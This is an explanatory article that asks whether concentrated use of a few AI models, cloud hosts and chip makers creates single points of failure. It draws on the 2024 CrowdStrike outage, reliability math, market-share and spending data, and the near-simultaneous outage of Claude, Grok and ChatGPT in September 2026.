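# Are a Few Heavily Used AI Systems a Single Point of Failure?

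## What is a single point of failure, and when does an AI system become one?

A single point of failure is a part whose failure stops or subverts a whole system because nothing else can take over in time. Engineers usually apply the term to physical things, such as the only pump on a cooling circuit or the only road into a valley. Researchers and regulators now ask whether it also fits artificial intelligence. The leading AI models cost so much to train that few companies train them. Most users reach these models over the internet through a provider, the company that runs a model and sells access to it. A deployer is an organization, such as a bank, hospital or software firm, that builds a provider's model into its own work or products.

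*The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper on AI and the British rules that protect firms against breakdowns, describes how firms create a shared weakness when each sensibly picks a model that suits it. A small number of firms supply such models, and the infrastructure underneath them is more concentrated still, so a fault in one popular model affects all the firms using it at once. Some firms also use agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software tools, such as issuing a refund or changing a program, rather than only answering questions. An agent's mistakes take effect without anyone having to believe them first.

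### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The most familiar recent case of a single point of failure involved ordinary software. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, sells a program called the Falcon sensor that watches customers' computers for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. Between full updates, CrowdStrike sends the sensor small files that describe new attack patterns.

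CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February 2024, when a new version of the sensor introduced a kind of pattern with 21 input fields, but the surrounding code supplied only 20. Nobody noticed for five months, partly because the tests and the early pattern files all had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out a file that needed the 21st value. The sensor tried to read past the end of a list of 20, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's checking tool had passed the file because it also assumed 21 inputs. The company released such files to all machines without stages, so the fault could not show up in a small group first.

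CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 (*Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)*, 2024). Microsoft estimated that it hit 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines (*Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage*, 2024). CrowdStrike reported that more than 97% of sensors were online again by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July (*Remediation and Guidance Hub*, 2024). The count normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the 99% figure amounts to full recovery, ten days after the crash.

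The CrowdStrike outage affected less than 1% of machines, and Microsoft attributes its wide impact to the many CrowdStrike customers that run critical services. It stopped flights and shut down banks and some hospital operations, as Healthcare Brew's *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage* recounts. At Mass General Brigham, the largest health system in Massachusetts, 45,000 computers crashed and staff turned to paper records. Paper was their fallback, the term for another model, a simpler program or a human procedure that takes over when the main system fails. Because staff could keep patient notes on paper, the failure of CrowdStrike's sensor was a nuisance and an expense for that task, but the sensor was a single point of failure for any task without a paper version.

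### Dependence, authority and switching time

Whether something is a single point of failure depends on who relies on it, for which task, and how long that task can wait. A workable test for an AI system is to check how much people and organisations rely on it, what it has authority to do, and how long they would need to replace it.

Dependence is the amount and importance of the work that runs through the system. Market share is a poor measure of it, because a model with a tenth of the market could handle every emergency call in a region, while one with half the market could be used mostly for minor tasks such as rewriting holiday messages.

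Authority is how much the system can do without a human. In the CrowdStrike case, a file written by the supplier took effect on customers' machines before they had checked it. CrowdStrike has since given customers more control over when and where such files arrive. Similarly, an AI model that drafts a payment instruction for a clerk has less authority than an agent that sends the payment, because an alert clerk can catch a bad draft.

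Switching time is how long a deployer needs to move its work to a fallback that does the job acceptably. Whether that is too long depends on how long an interruption the work can tolerate. If an insurer needs two weeks to move its claims letters to another model and the letters can wait three, losing the model is an inconvenience. If the same insurer uses the model to approve emergency medical treatment abroad, and patients can wait an hour, two weeks is far too long. The fallback also has to handle enough of the work. A team of ten people may count as a fallback on paper but handle only a small part of what the model handled.

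An AI system that stops working is a single point of failure when important work depends on it and switching to an alternative takes longer than the work can wait. The system's authority to act matters most when it keeps running but does the wrong thing. The delay then runs from the first bad action, so it includes the time the deployer takes to notice the problem as well as the time to switch. A fallback that is ready in five minutes helps little if the problem goes unnoticed for days.

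### Stopping, erring and being turned

An AI system can fail its dependants in three ways, and the remedies differ enough that lumping them together causes trouble.

An AI system can stop working because its servers go down or its provider ends the service. Everyone notices at once, and a working fallback fixes the problem.

A heavily used AI model can make the same mistake for every deployer that gives it the same kind of case, whether that is a tax question or a patient's scan. Each deployer sees only its own cases, and the wrong answers look like any others. A backup that starts only when the main system stops won't help, because the main system is still running.

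An attacker, or someone with legitimate control of an AI system, can also turn it against its users by making it leak information, commit sabotage or mislead them while it appears to work normally. The more authority deployers have given the system, the more harm that person can do.

*The AI Resilience Gap* similarly lists four problems that would affect every dependent firm at once: correlated failure, systematic bias, loss of availability and an exploited vulnerability.

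The part that fails may be the provider, a data centre, shared software or a person rather than the model. A model consists of its weights, the stored numbers that training produced, and whoever holds a copy can run it. If several companies hold copies and one goes bankrupt, the others can keep running the model. If only the provider holds them, a failure at the provider can make the model unavailable to everyone. A data centre can fail while the provider and the weights are unaffected, and it may take down two rival providers who rent space in it. Shared software can fail on many machines at once, as the Falcon sensor did on millions of machines that each had its own copy. A person can also be the point of failure. The controller, meaning whoever can change, direct or switch off a system, may be a provider, an insider or a government with power over it, and one order from a controller can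 stop a service whose machines are all working.

This makes it easy to overcount independent systems. If a hospital buys a transcription tool from one supplier and a triage tool from another, and both suppliers call the same model, both tools depend on one system, though the hospital may believe they are independent.

### Why two systems may fail together

Common-cause failure is the failure of several supposedly separate parts from one shared cause. In *Common Cause Failures*, a set of teaching slides on risk assessment, Rausand divides the shared cause into a root cause, which explains why an item failed, and a coupling factor, which explains why several items failed. He looks for coupling factors by looking for similarities, such as the same design, software, maintenance staff, procedures or location. In the CrowdStrike outage, the root cause was the missing 21st input, and the coupling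 factor was that millions of machines received the same file.

Common-cause failures need not happen at the same time. In one of Rausand's examples, rising humidity in a room makes every gas detector there more likely to fail, though they may fail a long time apart. Similarly, a flaw that many AI deployers share could surface at one firm this week and at another next month. Rausand distinguishes common-cause failure from cascading failure, in which the first item to fail shifts its load onto its neighbours until they fail too. An example of a cascade would be an AI provider going down and its customers overwhelming a rival.

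Engineers put a number on the shared part with the beta factor, which the reliability analyst Fleming introduced and which, according to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), is still the default in industrial safety standards such as IEC 61508. Beta (β) is the fraction of a component's failures that come from events which also take down its partner. Suppose that two systems each fail with probability p. Of that, βp comes from shared causes and (1−β)p from troubles of their own. Both are down if the shared event happens, or if each has its own trouble at the same time. Adding the two gives

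P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1−β)p)²

If p = 1% and β = 0.1, the shared term is 0.1% and the other is 0.9% squared, or 0.0081%, for a total of about 0.108%. If the two systems were fully independent, the total would be 1% squared, or 0.01%. If p is the share of the year that each system is down, both would be down at once for about 53 minutes a year with full independence, and for nearly nine and a half hours with a tenth of each system's downtime shared.

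Almost all of the 0.108% comes from the shared term. Under the simple model, in which a shared event disables the whole group, adding a third system with the same p and β lowers the total only to about 0.1%. Reducing β therefore helps more than adding systems.

*Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* gives 1% to 10% as the usual range of β for well-designed redundant equipment, with larger values where components share an environment, a design or maintenance. Its scenario for poorly separated equipment uses 20%, which makes the chance of joint failure in the example above about 0.21%, and its stressed scenario uses 50%, which makes it about 0.5%. These are engineering figures, and AI systems may not fall in the same range. β also probably differs among the three kinds of failure. Two providers in different data centres may have a low β for stoppages and a much higher one for shared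 errors, because their models trained on much of the same text. Correlated errors, the mistakes that different systems tend to make on the same cases, can be measured, and researchers have found them among AI models.

### From Microsoft's monopoly to AI models

Twenty years earlier, security specialists Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) made a version of this argument about desktop computers in *CyberInsecurity*. They held that Microsoft's dominance was dangerous whatever the quality of its code. Windows then made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States. They reasoned that an attack on computers threatens a whole society only if it hits something unique and indispensable, such as the computer that handles emergency calls, or spreads unchecked from machine to machine. A government can assign experts to protect a few unique machines, but not millions of ordinary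 computers that nearly all have the same flaws and whose owners know little about security.

Geer and colleagues distinguished redundancy from diversity, and the distinction applies directly to AI. Spare machines protect against random faults but not against an attack that exploits a flaw they all share. Protecting against that requires machines of different kinds. Geer and colleagues also noted that users could not easily leave, because Microsoft had tied its applications tightly to its operating system and everyone else used Office. Switching therefore took a long time, and Microsoft had reasons to keep it that way. They wanted Microsoft to publish its interfaces and support its applications on rival platforms, and they proposed that no operating system should exceed 50% of the installed base in a critical industry or in government.

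The report's publisher, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, had warned of the dangers of software monopolies during the American antitrust case against Microsoft, though it said the authors had reached their conclusions independently. The report's estimate that Microsoft's systems would have 15 to 35 times as many flaws as competing ones deserves little weight, because it rests on a rule of thumb that complexity grows with the square of the amount of code. The report's reasoning about redundancy does not depend on that estimate.

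Critics answered at once. Internet News' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* quoted a commentator named Gartenberg, who argued that any popular system attracts attackers, that Macintosh users had plenty of viruses when Apple's share was larger, and that the real weakness was the connection between machines. He may well have been right that a more even market would have suffered just as many attacks. But each attack could have done less damage, because a worm that runs on a third of machines does not take down the other two thirds.

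Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of the consulting company @Stake after the report came out. By 2006, according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006), he felt vindicated because Microsoft had announced that it would add code-scrambling diversity to Windows Vista to make the system harder to attack with viruses and worms. This change added variety within one company's product without limiting its market share.

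The CrowdStrike outage fits the 2003 argument only in part. The supplier delivered the fault directly, so it did not spread from machine to machine, and the sensor ran on far fewer than 50% of all Windows machines. A rule based on installed copies across the whole market would not have flagged the risk.

In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) trace the idea of monoculture from Geer and colleagues to the computer scientists Kleinberg and Raghavan. In 2021, Kleinberg and Raghavan studied algorithmic monoculture, the reliance of many decision-makers on the same algorithm, and found that the group can end up worse off even when the algorithm is better for each member individually. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues extend this concern to today's large models, many of which learn from overlapping data or from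 one another's outputs.

Governments took up the issue in the International AI Safety Report, a periodic review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) already had a section on market concentration and single points of failure. In its example, an attacker floods a widely used AI service with traffic, and public infrastructure that relies on the service goes down with it. The full *International AI Safety Report* (2025) kept the section, listed among the systemic risks, and defined a single point of failure as a part in a larger system whose failure disrupts the entire system. That definition leaves out whether anything else can take over in time, so it would also cover a part whose loss disrupts the system for an hour before the backup starts. The 2025 edition warned that flaws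 in a dominant model could cause simultaneous failures in finance, healthcare and other sectors. Its examples were hypothetical, and it acknowledged that there was little research on predicting or mitigating such failures and no established method for modelling their effects.

The 2026 edition moved market concentration from its own place among the systemic risks to the chapter on risk management. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, lists the systemic risks in its summary of that edition as effects on the labour market, risks to human autonomy, and AI companions. The risk management chapter of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has a passage headed "Widespread reliance on a small number of models creates single points of failure". The heading is more definite than anything in the 2025 text, but the passage describes what a fault could do and gives no example of a fault that had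 those effects.

But it makes two new points. Repairing a model after deployment is difficult because the repair disrupts the work of everyone who uses it. Models that look independent may also share vulnerabilities, because separately developed systems seem to process information in similar ways. Adding a second provider may therefore reduce β in the formula above by less than the deployer expects.

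## How concentrated is AI use, and what do these systems control?

An AI service depends on several layers of suppliers. A company such as OpenAI sells an assistant to the public and also sells businesses access to the model behind it. Both run in data centres that the company largely rents from cloud companies, and those data centres need specialised chips. Some layers are much more concentrated than others, and the most concentrated is probably the one where users can switch most easily.

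### Assistants for the public

OpenAI's ChatGPT leads every recent count, but its share ranges from under half to more than four-fifths depending on what the analysts counted. Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026) reports estimates of visits to assistants' websites from Similarweb, a web analytics firm. In September 2026, ChatGPT had 56.4% of visits, down from 71.8% in October 2025, while Google's Gemini had 25.0% and Anthropic's Claude had 9.6%. ChatGPT's visits still grew slightly during 2026, but its rivals' visits grew much faster.

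Those figures exclude phone apps. The marketing agency Graphite added Similarweb's estimates for apps and arrived at 81.4% for ChatGPT, 6.8% for Claude and 5% for Gemini between July and September, according to a Russian news report, *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026). Similarweb sells the data, and Graphite sells services that help websites show up in search results and AI answers, according to Search Engine Journal's *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* (2026).

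The 5% share for Gemini looks too low. Graphite estimated 76 billion sessions in September across the six assistants it covered, and 5% of that is 3.8 billion. Similarweb counted 2.6 billion browser visits to Gemini, which leaves about 1.2 billion sessions for the app. Clubic's *ChatGPT représente désormais 95 % du trafic envoyé par les IA* (2026) reports that Google claims a billion monthly users for the app, so the average user would open it about once a month. Either most of those users rarely use Gemini, or the estimate misses a lot of use.

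Both counts also leave out assistants inside other products. Meta AI, which is built into Instagram, Facebook, WhatsApp and Messenger, reached 1.2 billion monthly users by March 2026 (Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Isn’t Replacing Google, It’s Layering On Top* (2026)). The shares are different again among American phone users. *New Data* (Kantrowitz, 2026) cites figures from the app analytics firm Apptopia that put ChatGPT at 45.3% of daily users in January 2026, Gemini at 25.1%, and Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, at 15.2%.

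Apptopia also found that 20% of chatbot users had at least two of the apps by the end of 2025, up from 5% two years earlier. Someone who wants help with a letter can change assistants in minutes, so even if ChatGPT stopped working entirely, most of its users would suffer little lasting harm. Shared errors and misuse are more worrying at this layer. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, and they would have no particular reason to switch if its answers were subtly wrong.

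### Businesses that pay for models

The best evidence on which models businesses buy comes from Ramp, a billing platform that can analyse its customers' spending. Ramp's economist Kharazian (2026) found in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that 44.8% of customers paid Anthropic in October 2026, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. Altogether, 56.8% paid for some AI product.

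The shares for Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4%, but only 56.8% of the businesses paid any AI provider. So at least 28.6% must have paid both, which is half of all the businesses that paid for AI. That is encouraging for anyone worried about reliance on one provider, but a second subscription is not automatically a fallback. A company might use Claude to write software and ChatGPT for office work, with neither set up to take over from the other.

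Ramp's data cover mostly American companies and show who pays a provider, not how much they use it, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (2026). They probably also understate Anthropic's adoption. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude through their own clouds and bill the customer, so a business that buys Claude this way would most likely appear in Ramp's records as a customer of the cloud company. These sales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026).

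The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) states that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September 2026. The bank appears to have used Ramp's figure for that month, 55.9%, which covers a sample of more than 85,000 American businesses that chose Ramp, not all businesses.

Some of the most quoted market shares come from investors. Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm, put Anthropic at 32% of business use in mid-2025, OpenAI at 25% and Google at 20%. Menlo surveyed 150 technical decision-makers, and it has invested heavily in Anthropic, as TechBriefly's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in enterprise AI market* (2025) reports. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, from the venture capital firm a16z, instead gives OpenAI about 56% of what large companies spend on models. Part of the gap exists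 because Menlo measured use in finished products and a16z measured spending. Payment records are stronger evidence than either survey.

In Ramp's data, 1% of businesses account for 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses, and most of that 1% are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. The median business in the top 1% spends about $10,200 per employee per month on AI, compared with $16.32 for the median business overall. If Claude or ChatGPT stopped working, a few thousand companies might be in serious trouble while most others lost a convenience. The wider effects would depend on who relies on those few thousand companies. For example, if a software firm builds a model into a scheduling system for hospitals, the hospitals depend on the model too, but their own AI spending would not show it.

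The leading AI suppliers can change quickly. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in Ramp's index only in April 2026, after quadrupling its share in a year, and Kharazian expects SpaceXAI to make it a three-way race. This suggests that no supplier is irreplaceable, which is a reasonable argument for worrying less about concentration. However, rising adoption mostly shows how fast businesses can add a provider, not how fast they can move work that already depends on one.

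### Cloud hosting and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. They take each company's percentage share of a market, square it and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. A market split equally among four companies scores 4 × 25², or 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score, which is easier to picture than the index.

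Cloud hosting is the best layer for this calculation because Synergy Research Group estimates revenue across the whole market every quarter, and the largest companies publish accounts that offer a rough check. Amazon reported cloud revenue of $46 billion for the third quarter of 2026, which is 27% of Synergy's $167.7 billion total. Synergy's own figure for Amazon is 26%, with Microsoft at 19% and Google at 16%, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Twelve smaller companies have about 1% each. ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) supplies the companies in between: Alibaba and Oracle at 4% each, SpaceXAI at 3%, and CoreWeave and Anthropic at 2% each. The sum is

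26² + 19² + 16² + 2(4²) + 3² + 2(2²) + 12(1²) = 1,354

That is equivalent to between seven and eight equal-sized companies. Rounding in the published shares could shift the total by up to about 100 points, and companies too small for Synergy to list would add only a few points.

The choice of analyst matters more than the rounding. For the last quarter of 2025, Synergy gave the three leaders 28%, 21% and 14% (TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*). Omdia, another research firm, gave them 32%, 22% and 12% (TechRadar's *Cloud spending soars as hyperscalers up AI investment* (2026)). The squares of those three shares alone add up to 1,421 using Synergy's figures and 1,652 using Omdia's.

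The same calculation for public assistants gives about 3,900 using Similarweb's website visits, equivalent to 2.6 equal-sized companies. Using Graphite's count, which includes apps, it gives about 6,700, equivalent to 1.5 companies. Assistants are far more concentrated than clouds by either measure. Ramp's percentages cannot be used in this calculation because many businesses pay several providers, so the percentages are not shares of a single total.

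A bigger problem with using the HHI to identify single points of failure is that it treats every company as independent. Suppose two AI companies split a market evenly, for an index of 5,000. If both rent space in the same data centre, a failure there could disrupt the whole market, as it could under a monopoly. Synergy's table contains a mild case of this problem, because it lists Anthropic as a separate cloud provider although Anthropic rents much of its computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

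### Rivals on the same machines

OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the demand for AI computing power. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) adds up signed contracts and finds $730 billion for OpenAI and $672 billion for Anthropic. AIStockWire is a small site that did its own tally, and its total includes contracts at their maximum value. But a German stock-market report, *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz* (2026), gives the same total for OpenAI and breaks it down by supplier. Hindustan Times takes the corresponding figures for Anthropic from the company's prospectus for its stock-market listing.

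| Supplier | OpenAI's commitment ($ billion) | Anthropic's commitment ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 300 | none listed |
| Microsoft | 250 | 44.9 |
| Amazon | 138 | 110 |
| Google | no figure | 114.5 |
| SpaceXAI | none listed | up to 120.5 |
| CoreWeave | 22 | none listed |
| Cerebras | 20 | none listed |

Amazon and Microsoft supply both OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI has bought some capacity from Google as well. A bank that uses an OpenAI model and keeps Claude as its fallback could therefore lose both to a single fault at Amazon. The likelihood is unclear because the contracts do not specify which building serves which customer. Some of the capacity is also for training new models, and Oracle's contract with OpenAI only starts in 2027. The table is good evidence that β, the share of failures that hit two systems together, is above zero for stoppages at OpenAI and Anthropic,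 but it gives no way to estimate how far above.

Anthropic also rents computing capacity from a direct competitor, SpaceXAI. It has agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which Anthropic expected in December 2026 (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026)). The capacity includes Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, according to Forkast. SpaceXAI makes Grok, so a business that planned to replace Claude with Grok in an emergency would be moving to the company that owns some of the machines Claude runs on.

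Buying from many suppliers could make Anthropic's service more resilient, but its prospectus states that moving workloads to other providers would be "costly, time-consuming" and could make its computing less efficient. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that the prospectus also warns that reliance on a few partners could "adversely affect our access to compute". These warnings cast doubt on Forkast's claim that no single political or supply failure can halt the service. They are weak evidence of how likely trouble is, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. When OpenAI told investors that Microsoft provides "a substantial portion of our financing and compute", its spokesperson called the passage a standard legal disclosure (Mint's *OpenAI warns Microsoft could be a ‘risk factor’ in its business*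 (2026)). Still, Anthropic's lawyers are a more credible source than a news site on whether the company can move quickly.

The suppliers depend on the AI companies too. According to the German report, OpenAI has promised its suppliers more than 14 times its annual revenue, which is roughly $50 billion and almost 20% below its internal plan. At their maximum value, OpenAI's contracts equal about 45% of Oracle's order backlog, 37% of Microsoft's and 24% of Amazon's. If OpenAI could not pay, some of the losses would fall on the companies that host its rivals. Amazon and Microsoft could surely keep their data centres running, but Oracle, which has about $167 billion of debt, would have a harder time.

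The pattern is similar for chips. Anthropic uses chips designed by Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and Dina (2026) reports in *TensorWave OpenAI deal* that OpenAI has agreed to rent 457 megawatts of AMD-based capacity over six years. This variety protects both companies against a flaw in any one design. But both name Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips for other firms to sell, as a risk. OpenAI warned investors that a regional conflict affecting TSMC could cause "severe disruptions", and Anthropic reported that TSMC has at times been unable to meet demand. Designers' shares of chip sales don't show this dependence, because competing designers can use the same factories. If TSMC halted production, chips already in data centres would keep working, so AI companies would stop growing long before their services stopped.

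### A ladder of authority

Market shares and contracts show who supplies a model. They do not show what a deployer lets the model do. It helps to put uses on a ladder with four rungs:

1. The system advises, and a person decides what to do.
2. The system drafts an action, and nothing happens until a person approves it.
3. The system acts, and a person watching can stop it.
4. The system acts alone.

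AI systems often have more control in practice than their official descriptions suggest. A clerk who must approve 2,000 payments in an eight-hour day has about 14 seconds for each, which is enough to press a button but not to check an invoice. An agent that can delete a database in two seconds is acting alone if its supervisor checks on it once an hour, even if the policy calls it supervised.

Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October 2026, a share Kharazian attributes to coding agents. A coding agent can sit anywhere on the ladder. It can suggest a line, write a change for a programmer to review, run commands while the programmer watches, or put its own changes into a live product. The same tool can do all four depending on its settings, so a complete list of who uses which coding agent would not show how much authority each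 agent has.

Customer service grew from 0.8% of that spending in June to 13.3% in October, and Kharazian thinks chatbots may be the reason. A chatbot's reply is advice to the customer, but for the company the system is acting alone, because no employee sees the reply before the customer does. The spending data would not distinguish a chatbot that issues refunds from one that only explains the refund policy.

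Finance companies are among the heaviest spenders in Ramp's data, but payment records don't show whether a model summarises company reports for an analyst or places trades. Government use is even harder to assess because Ramp's index covers businesses. The best-known case in defence is Anthropic's refusal in early 2026 to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, as Infobae recounts. That dispute concerned the highest level of control, so it offers little evidence of how much control AI has in existing military uses.

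Driverless fleets are the clearest case of a system that acts alone. No remote employee can brake for a driverless taxi when a child runs into the road. These taxis typically run on driving software that their operator develops, so the market shares of ChatGPT and Claude have little bearing on them. The concentration is within each fleet. If every car runs the same software, a fault affects all of them, even if the operator has a tiny share of the city's traffic.

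### Claims that go further than the evidence

Surveys tend to find much more dependence than payments suggest. Zapier, an automation company, polled 500 American executives in 2026. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) reports from the poll that 47% of enterprises would stop functioning properly if their main AI supplier shut off its service tomorrow. That figure reflects executives' opinions about an event that most of their companies have never tested. In the same poll, 27% of enterprises relied on AI suppliers for nearly all of their operations. Both figures are hard to reconcile with a median spend of $16.32 per employee per month, less than a dollar per working day.

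The comparison isn't decisive, because Zapier asked about enterprises while Ramp's sample includes many small businesses, and because a few cents' worth of computing could do work as important as routing an ambulance. But if nearly half of large companies couldn't function without one AI supplier, their spending would probably be closer to that of Ramp's top 10%, who pay about $800 per employee per month.

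Adoption figures can be misread in the same way. In a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly uses AI in at least one part of the business. Benaich (2026), an AI investor with no obvious reason to play adoption down, cautions in *AI adoption in 2026* that this does not prove use across the whole enterprise. The figure also does not show whether the AI advises or acts.

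BrightEdge, which sells tools that track how brands appear in chatbot answers, linked 96% of AI agents' real-time web activity in June 2026 to OpenAI. According to Clubic, BrightEdge was counting visits that an AI makes to a website on a user's behalf. Some of those visits may have ended in a purchase or a booking, but the 96% also includes visits where an agent only opened a page to help answer a question. The figure is therefore evidence that OpenAI dominates automated browsing, but not that its agents control much.

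### Which services depend on which model?

To find out whether a model is a single point of failure, someone would need to list essential services, such as emergency dispatch or the payment system, and identify the models each one uses. None of the counts above does this. Similarweb and Graphite measure traffic, Ramp measures payments and Synergy measures cloud revenue.

A useful register would record which model a service uses, which supplier and cloud provide it, what rung of the ladder the model is on, and how long the service could run without the model. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act is a partial precedent. Since January 2025, it has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, but that register covers only one industry and is organized by contract rather than by model. It is unclear whether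 any authority keeps a register that identifies the models in use, or even a register of contracts for hospitals, power grids and emergency services.

Outsiders would struggle to list who depends on each AI company, because the companies do not publish their customers' names. ITPro reports that two customers each accounted for 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, but Anthropic's prospectus names neither.

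## What happens when a heavily used AI service stops?

On the morning of Thursday 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT failed within an hour and a half of each other. Outages at one AI company are common, as Walker noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* (2026), but three companies rarely have them at once.

Times in the table are in UTC, seven hours ahead of California in September. An API is the connection through which other companies' software sends requests to a model.

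| Service | Trouble began | Company declared it over | What failed | Company's stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:26 | 16:16 | Website, API, Claude Code (for programming), Claude Cowork (for office work) | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 13:30 | 17:05 | Website, phone apps, API, Grok on X | An outage at a data centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT | 14:43 | 16:55 | ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | A routing error |

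These times come from the companies' statements and status pages, which Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*, ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* and Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) report with small differences. OpenAI fixed its routing error at 15:17, but its status page later recorded another period of errors. All three services were therefore failing at the same time for between 34 and 93 minutes.

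Anthropic and OpenAI both described "elevated errors", meaning some requests failed while others went through. Anthropic did not list Claude Sonnet 5, one of its cheaper models, among those affected by the long outage, though that model had failed separately for 19 minutes earlier that morning. Software that could switch to Sonnet 5 may have kept working.

Most of the complaints concerned ChatGPT. According to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*, Downdetector, a website that collects users' reports of problems, received more than 340,000 about ChatGPT worldwide, the most for any ChatGPT outage in over a year. In the United States, reports peaked at about 35,000 for ChatGPT and 1,400 for Claude, although Claude's problems lasted longer. The gap probably reflects how many people use each service more than how badly each one failed.

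The disruption also affected people who used none of the three directly. Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from several companies, blamed its problems that day on Grok and Claude. Having several suppliers did not protect it, because two of them failed at the same time. Tauschek argues in *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* (2026) that interruptions are more disruptive when agents are involved. A chatbot failure loses the user one reply, but an agent that fails halfway through a long job may leave half-finished changes that someone has to find and sort out.

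Many organisations probably noticed little. During an outage that involved Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, the IT department at the University of Iowa reported seeing no direct impact on campus users. This is weak evidence, because an IT department mostly hears from people who ask for help, but it fits the payment data, in which the median business spends very little on AI.

### Why did three rivals fail on the same morning?

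Nobody has confirmed a common cause. Xinhua reported the next day that public information did not establish one, and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* agreed. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud outages that day, and Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, told ITPro that its services were running normally. Some news coverage blamed Microsoft's Azure East US data centres, but Notebookcheck found no matching entry in Microsoft's outage history. Public status pages can miss problems, so a hidden shared dependency remains possible.

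Shared hosting is the most natural explanation for why Claude and Grok failed within minutes of each other. SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners" for the Memphis outage, and Anthropic rents all of the Colossus 1 data centre there. But when Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) appeared, Anthropic had not said whether its trouble was connected to Memphis, and SpaceXAI had not explained what went wrong there.

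The layout in Memphis complicates this explanation. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX leased out Colossus 1 after it ran into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the site to its other data centres. Bug's Croatian report, *SpaceX iznajmio Anthropicu cijeli Colossus 1*, adds that Grok now uses Colossus 2 and 3, and that the sites SpaceX tried to link are more than 16 kilometres from Colossus 1. If Claude and Grok run in different buildings, a fire or failed cooling system in one would not stop both, but a fault in a shared power supply or network could. SpaceXAI referred only to its "Memphis compute center", so it is unclear which site failed.

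Shared hosting does not easily explain ChatGPT's outage, because OpenAI has no listed contract with SpaceXAI and gave its own cause. Some users on X suggested a domino effect, in which people locked out of Claude and Grok turned to ChatGPT and overloaded it. Tauschek describes how software could make this worse. Programs often repeat failed requests automatically, and some switch to another provider when one fails, so a rival could receive many extra requests just as people are turning to it too.

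ChatGPT failed 77 minutes after Claude, so people switching from Claude could have overloaded it, but there were probably too few of them. Claude's website gets about a sixth as many visits as ChatGPT's, so even if every visitor had switched, ChatGPT's traffic would have risen by only about 17%. An overload of Codex is more plausible, because programmers who lose Claude Code have an obvious reason to open it. However, software that switches providers automatically would mostly have sent its requests to OpenAI's API, and the reports list only parts of ChatGPT and Codex as affected. ChatGPT can also fail without any new users. In another incident, OpenAI traced a 40-minute failure to a routing change that sent far too much of its normal traffic to a small part of its capacity.

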